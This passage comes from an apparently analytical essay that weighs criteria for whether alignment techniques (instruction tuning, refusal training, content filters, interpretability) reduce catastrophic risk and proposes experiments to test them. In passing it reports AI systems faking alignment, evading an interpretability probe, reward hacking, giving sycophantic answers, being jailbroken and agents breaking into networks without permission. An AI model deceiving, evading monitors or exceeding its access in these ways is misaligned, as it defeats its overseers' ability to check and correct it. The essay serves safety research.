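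Supporters of this view still want more public money for alignment research, particularly for unusual ideas that current funders ignore, even though the view seems to imply that only companies need to fund it. The two positions are compatible because outside funding could matter most while a safety technique is still too expensive for companies, and matter less once they adopt it. Solar power followed a similar path, with governments and researchers spending decades making it cheaper before it could compete without help.

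Anthropic's weapons filters are a better example of this than RLHF. They went from adding about 24% to the cost of running a model to adding less than 1%, though most customers gain nothing from them. The filters still add some cost, but so little that a company needs only a modest reason to use them. However, Anthropic did most of this work itself to meet its own safety policy, so the case provides little evidence about what public funding would have added.

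The analogy has a serious weakness. A city that replaces coal with solar power cuts its emissions whatever its motives, because solar is both cheaper and cleaner. A company that adopts a cheaper or more popular alignment technique gets a better product but may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The 31 papers on human feedback are good evidence that companies adopt profitable techniques, but no evidence that those techniques reduce catastrophic risk as reliably as solar panels reduce emissions.

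Subsidies for alignment would also invite safetywashing, because a government can't measure alignment the way it can measure a solar farm's electricity output. Supporters concede that the profitable methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models can find new ways around human oversight.

### "Product development in disguise"

Dai, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that commercial incentives have shaped what the field means by alignment. She wrote the essay early in the competition between ChatGPT and Claude. In her account, researchers narrowed alignment to getting an AI system to try to do what a person wants. This definition made alignment easier to study, and it also conveniently described what a company needs from a product.

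Dai objects to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to Anthropic's version of it, in which an AI model does much of the rating. Both train a chatbot to give answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. She calls focus groups the original RLHF. She argues that choosing values for a generally useful product is easier than choosing values that would prevent a catastrophe, and that averaging people's opinions is easier than dealing with their disagreements.

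She also thinks these methods mainly change how a chatbot sounds. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei with demanding parents, although both had learned not to use racial slurs. Some of the principles used to train Claude select for the answer that "indicates" or "implies" good intentions, which rewards a model for appearing to have them.

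Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions suit products so well. She does not want companies to stop this research. She accepts that it might help with concrete harms, and that a company could build a product and prevent disasters at the same time.

The 2024 review gives her some support, since human feedback was by far the largest area. But that area includes debate and other attempts to supervise systems that people cannot easily judge, which did little for the products of the time. Nearly a quarter of the papers were about interpretability, which aims to understand what happens inside a model rather than how a chatbot comes across. Her argument also doesn't explain why researchers invented the basic human feedback method, since Christiano and colleagues developed it five years before ChatGPT, though the need to sell a chatbot can explain why companies invested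 so heavily in it.

*Brainrot* (2026) counted about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, a rise from about 9% of all papers to about 12%. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that research on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, which studies the theory of goals and agency, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

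We would expect these changes if products were shaping the field, and *Whose Safety?* links the growth of safeguards and red-teaming to the release of chatbots. Part of the change may be chance, since the 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers. The figures also combine research by companies with research by everyone else.

Researchers may also have focused on chatbots for reasons unrelated to profit. They tend to study the systems that exist, and chatbots gave them something on which to test attacks and defenses. MIRI, which did not sell chatbots, was long a leading supporter of agent foundations but moved away from it because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

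## Proposed criteria, applied to the four techniques

Researchers have proposed several criteria for distinguishing work that makes a catastrophe less likely from work that mainly makes AI systems more useful. Nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe directly, so each criterion relies on a substitute that is easier to observe, such as a pair of test scores or the subject of the research. Each criterion can mislead when its substitute doesn't accurately reflect the risk.

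### A checklist for researchers

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a checklist of 15 questions that researchers can answer about their own papers. The checklist covers existential risks, which are catastrophes that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

The first eight questions are about how the work would affect advanced AI in the long run. Researchers name the failure it would prevent, or an indirect benefit such as cheaper safety features, and describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick boxes if, for example, their results are fragile or their method depends on people being reliable. The next six questions are about the balance between safety and capability. Researchers explain why the work improves safety more than capability, then describe a way it could bring dangerous AI closer. In the final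 question, they can note any doubts. Ticks generally count against the work, though Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive.

Researchers tick one box if their work advances general capabilities and another if it strongly trades off against capability or economic value. The second box matters because companies are unlikely to adopt safety measures with such trade-offs unless regulations force them to. To avoid both ticks, a technique has to add little general capability and sacrifice little capability or economic value, and Anthropic's latest weapons filter comes close to doing both.

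Adversarial training trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika credit it with improving the balance between safety and capabilities, since it makes the classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. They also note that most image classifiers in real use are trained without it because of the cost. A technique can do well on the checklist and still reduce no risk because nobody uses it.

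### Two completed checklists

Several teams have filled in the checklist for their own papers. RLHF usually treats all raters as equally reliable, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied this weakness in *The Expertise Problem*. They simulated four raters with different areas of expertise. A simulated walking robot scored an average of 890 when the best-qualified rater judged each comparison, and 259 when the rater was chosen at random. *Representation Engineering* (2023) is an interpretability paper about reading and steering concepts such as honesty inside a language model.

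Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede that learning rewards from people has already improved language models, could bring dangerous AI closer, and could let more people train AI systems for antisocial purposes. They argue that their work may help AI make progress on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, and not only on easily measured ones, such as getting people to click on links. They admit that their test tasks were unrealistically simple, and they refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view. They expect better reward modelling to reduce existential risk overall, but say they are uncertain.

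*Representation Engineering* is more confident. It says the work doesn't broadly improve capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed, and that it directly reduces the danger from AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. The paper suggests one possible harm, that people may worry less about such deception and race harder. Yet its answer to the last question claims "traction" on deception because the work can influence whether a model lies, and that claim could itself make people worry less.

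Part of this contrast comes from the techniques, since steering a fixed model probably adds less capability than improving RLHF. But getting a model to lie less in an experiment is weak evidence about a system trying to conceal something. Counting favourable answers would rank the two papers partly by how sure their authors were. The authors also have an interest in the result. Hendrycks helped write both the checklist and *Representation Engineering*, and he and Mazeika chose five papers as worked examples of research that reduces existential risk, including two of their own.

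Self-assessment is most useful when researchers disclose something specific that a reader would not have guessed. In the example about their paper on moral behaviour in text adventure games, Hendrycks and Mazeika reported that they had made a popular software library generate text more efficiently. They thought this mattered little because similar tools existed, and others can check whether they were right. By contrast, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) states that its authors removed all ideas about capabilities, which an outsider cannot verify. The checklist may still have done some good if it prompted them to remove those ideas.

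The tick boxes are less informative. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) describes how the values of individuals, organisations and countries can conflict. Hou and Green ticked the box for advancing safety along with "other capabilities or the study of AI", which almost any paper on AI advances.

### Safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety score and general capability. They think researchers should claim progress only if safety improves by more than the extra capability would have produced by default. They loosely call this improving the "safety-capabilities ratio". The ratio resembles the one that Guest and colleagues recommend to funders, but uses test scores instead of estimates of risk.

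Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. It could alert people to misuse, or to an AI system that has developed an unexpected goal. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so someone could improve the safety score by building a better classifier. Other methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy. One of them, outlier exposure, trains a detector on a wide variety of unusual examples, which also makes it better at spotting kinds of anomaly it wasn't trained on.

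Subtraction expresses the idea better than a ratio, which is undefined when capability does not change at all. If Δ*s* is the gain in the safety score, Δ*c* the gain in capability, and *b* the amount by which the safety score usually rises with each point of capability, then

differential gain = Δ*s* − *b*Δ*c*

If *b* is 1, a method that raises both accuracy and anomaly detection by 4 points has a differential gain of zero, while one that raises detection by 8 points without changing accuracy has a gain of 8.

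Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study the problems of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers already have plenty of problems to work on and can leave it to others to build the more capable models. Christiano's experience with debate gives the objection some support, since debate needed far larger models than he had expected.

A more basic weakness of the criterion is that the safety score may have nothing to do with catastrophe. A swearing filter improves scores on a test of polite language without adding any capability, so it meets the criterion perfectly. Tests of capability can also miss the effects of an idea that others develop later, as happened with asking models to think step by step. And researchers often rely on judgement where Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measurement. *HarmBench* (2024), a test of whether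 models keep refusing under attack, acknowledges that tools for finding jailbreaks could conceivably improve capabilities, but judges that their contribution to preventing misuse outweighs this.

### Correlation and persistence

Ren, Basart and colleagues recommend safety benchmarks that have a low correlation with capability. A useless benchmark can meet this criterion. The criterion also applies only to benchmarks, but funders and regulators usually want to judge techniques.

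According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that more capable models are also safer. Such a technique would raise the correlation between capability and every safety benchmark it affected. Someone who looked only at those correlations would mistake a major success in safety research for ordinary progress in capability.

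The correlation is therefore more useful for choosing problems, as part of the broader criterion of whether a problem will persist as models grow. Safety researchers should leave the problems that larger models will solve to the people already building larger models. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that safety may get only a small share of computing power once AI automates AI research, and that spending that share on making models more intelligent would be a mistake. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions should also improve as computing power grows. Automated red-teaming might meet this standard, but a method that relies on human raters to judge every answer would not.

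Applying the persistence criterion requires forecasts, which can be wrong. The researchers expected sycophancy to become more closely tied to scale, as TruthfulQA had, but scale had not solved it by the following April, when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o. Even a problem that scale eventually solves could cause a catastrophe before then.

### Ngo's axes

In *Defining alignment research*, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that it is very difficult to sort research by its effects. Great discoveries often turn out to be useful in several fields, as when physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that govern objects on earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and someone who considers alignment extremely hard may regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Ngo would instead judge research by its approach, along two axes.

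One criterion is how much a technique improves worst-case rather than average behaviour. Most AI research improves a model's usual performance, but preventing a catastrophe means preventing rare misbehaviour, including when the model predicts it won't be detected. Ngo compares this to computer security, where every programmer could in principle write secure software, but doing so usually takes a dedicated security team.

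Hendrycks and Mazeika's "nines of reliability" show why an average hides so much. A system that works with probability *p* has

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from two nines to three adds less than a point to a benchmark score but prevents nine failures in ten. GPT-6 Astra's 98.2% resistance to a fixed set of biology attacks comes to about 1.7 nines. Even this measure flatters a system under attack, because attackers look for the failures that remain. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accordingly treats the 0.1% of cases that a model fails as more informative than its score of 99.9%.

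Ngo's other axis is what researchers are trying to understand. He compares today's AI researchers to mid-twentieth-century behaviourist psychologists, who studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour and thought science could not study mental states. He prefers "cognitivist" research, which studies what happens inside a model, because he thinks it is more likely to predict how a very intelligent system will act in an unfamiliar situation. His table gives a typical example of each combination.

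| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building larger models | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Study of training algorithms | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right and capability research as work near the top left, though he calls the exact placements subjective. He thinks most AI research is neither, because it improves performance on narrow tasks.

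A reply to the post changes both axes and adds two. It replaces cognition with "gears-level" explanation, because a researcher can adjust something inside a model and learn only that the score went up. It replaces worst cases with robustness. A fragile method is good enough if people can fix each failure as it appears, but a robust one is necessary if even one failure would be unacceptable. The reply also favours precise, preferably mathematical, claims, and research that covers people as well as machines, because people are confused about what they want an AI system to do. Work with these qualities can also advance capabilities, but surface-level, fragile work is often enough for that and is unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

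These axes describe the direction of research, not how far it is likely to get. Agent foundations ranks highest in the table, but even MIRI moved away from it because it was too slow. Ngo was also thinking about misaligned systems, so his preference for studying cognition is a poor guide to misuse, where a weapons filter can stop an attacker even if nobody understands the model.

### Whether someone else would do the work

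Hendrycks and Mazeika rated how neglected each area of safety research was in 2022. They considered honesty and aversion to power among the most neglected, and interpretability and adversarial robustness among the least. Delaney and colleagues' later count of company papers fits these ratings well.

Neglect is easier to estimate than importance or the chance of progress, so people tend to give it too much weight. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that neglect can guide an individual researcher deciding what to do next, but is a bad guide for a whole research community or an influential grantmaker, because a crowded problem becomes neglected if everybody abandons it at once.

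The neglect criterion can conflict with the others. Consider a technique that makes an AI agent stop and ask before it enters a computer system it has no permission to use. Businesses would want it, because an agent that breaks into a supplier's network could lead to legal action against them. It would also correct the fault that appeared in the 2026 break-ins, which matters for loss of control. If the agent's abilities stayed the same, the technique would do very well on safety relative to capability but badly on neglect, because companies would pay for it themselves.

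The verdict to follow depends on who is deciding. A charity with one grant to give should probably fund something else. A regulator considering whether to require the technique can largely ignore that companies want it, except that this makes the rule cheaper to follow. Someone checking a company's claim that its agents have become safer needs to know only whether the claim is true.

### The four techniques compared

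In the table, "yes" favours classing the technique as risk reduction. Of the four techniques, Ngo placed only RLHF and interpretability on his axes. The entries for refusals and filters on those axes follow from his placement of adversarial robustness.

| Criterion | Instruction tuning | Refusal training | Content filters | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety improves more than capability | No. InstructGPT became much more useful, and it also followed harmful instructions better. | Probably. It withholds dangerous answers without adding new abilities. | Yes. A filter blocks answers and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. | Partly. Audits add little capability, but the field's benchmarks helped guide the design of Hyena. |
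| Low correlation with capability | No. Two tests of human preference had correlations of 62% and 79%. | Yes, in 2024. Jailbreak resistance had correlations of −28% to −43%. | Evidence missing. The 2024 study compared models, not filters. | Evidence missing. The study left interpretability out for lack of established benchmarks. |
| The problem persists as models grow | Partly. Preference scores rise with capability, but people will struggle to judge more advanced answers. | Probably. More capable models know more that an attacker could use. | Probably. Automated attackers have already matched or beaten the best human attacks. | Probably. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. |
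| Ngo's axes: worst cases and cognition | Partly. Ngo puts RLHF under engineering, between average and worst cases. | Partly. Refusals of weapons requests target rare attacks, but the work is engineering. | Partly. Weapons filters target rare attacks but do not explain the model. | Mostly. It studies cognition, though some of it only in average cases. |
| The reply's axis: robustness | No. RLHF repaired a misaligned model's conversation but not its behaviour as an agent. | No. Testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round on GPT-5.6. | Unclear. The best filter withstood 1,736 hours of testing, but attackers have since improved. | No. Researchers trained models to evade a probe completely. |
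| Companies would not do it anyway | No. Hardly anyone would pay for a model that ignores requests. | Partly. Companies want to avoid scandal, but they gain less from removing weapons knowledge. | Partly. Businesses want moderation filters, while weapons filters do little for customers. | Partly. Anthropic has done much of it, though customers rarely notice the results. |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because the first two rows overlap (both penalise gains that come with capability) and every row treats each technique in isolation. Refusal training works only on a model that can follow rules, so whatever refusals achieve is partly due to instruction tuning.

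The table also omits the best reason to doubt that weapons filters reduced risk in 2026, which is that Anthropic decided to put Claude Fable 5 on general sale partly because it had them. The rows describe only the techniques and the problems they address, not what a company does once it has a technique.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would take one specific route to catastrophe, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, and measure the risk from the same model with and without the technique. Comparing different models would not work; as Yu and colleagues point out, GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it is capable enough to help design a weapon.

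Uplift experiments, which measure how much more harm people could do with a model's help, already provide part of such a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track this in some form. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found few such experiments, and the companies' tasks, criteria and reporting methods differ too much to compare.

To test a safeguard, researchers could assign people at random to three groups: one with no model, one with an unprotected model and one with the protected model. All three would attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. If *N*, *U* and *S* are the groups' success rates, in that order, the safeguard removes this share of the uplift:

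( *U* − *S* ) / ( *U* − *N* )

Suppose 10% of participants succeed with no model, 30% with the unprotected model and 14% with the protected one. The safeguard has then removed 16 of the 20 points of uplift, or 80%. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 14%, but about 1,000 in each to detect the remaining difference between 14% and 10%. Finding out that a safeguard helps therefore takes far fewer participants than finding out whether it leaves some danger behind.

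The participants would also have to try hard. Volunteers who give up after two refusals would make almost any safeguard look effective, so researchers should pay them for success, allow weeks of effort, and let them share jailbreaks and use AI to find new ones.

To test for harm from a system's own actions, researchers need a high-stakes setting rather than an attacker. They would give an agent a difficult task, broad access and what looks like a real chance to cheat or sabotage something, inside a network whose isolation they had checked themselves. A developer can test a filter by switching it off, but to test a training method it would have to train two copies of the model, one with the method and one without. It would also have to suppress each copy's suspicion that it is being tested. To test an interpretability tool, researchers would compare investigators who have it with investigators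 who don't, and record what each group would advise the developer to do.

For each technique, at least one existing experiment meets some of these requirements.

| Technique | Closest experiment | Same model compared? | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Anthropic's attempt to repair a reward-hacking model with RLHF | Yes, before and after | A fault that arose without the researchers' hints |
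| Refusal training | OpenAI's comparison of refusals with safe completions | Yes, two versions | A determined attacker |
| Content filters | Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter | Yes, with and without | Human attackers, who had tested a stricter version |
| Interpretability | Anthropic's search for a hidden motive | Yes, with and without the tool | A dangerous motive, and a decision that depended on the result |

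None of these experiments measured how deployment changed, which can reverse the result. In the example with three groups, the safeguard cuts the uplift from 20 points to 4. If the company responds by giving more than five times as many would-be attackers access to the model, the total harm rises. The break-even increase in access is

( *U* − *N* ) / ( *S* − *N* )

A developer could make this measurable by recording, before it sees the results, when and to whom it would release the model with the safeguard and without it. An outside auditor could hold the record and compare it with what the developer later did. The developer might still slant the record, and the auditor could never observe the release that did not happen. But Anthropic has already published one such estimate, of how long it would have had to delay Fable 5 for a better biology filter.
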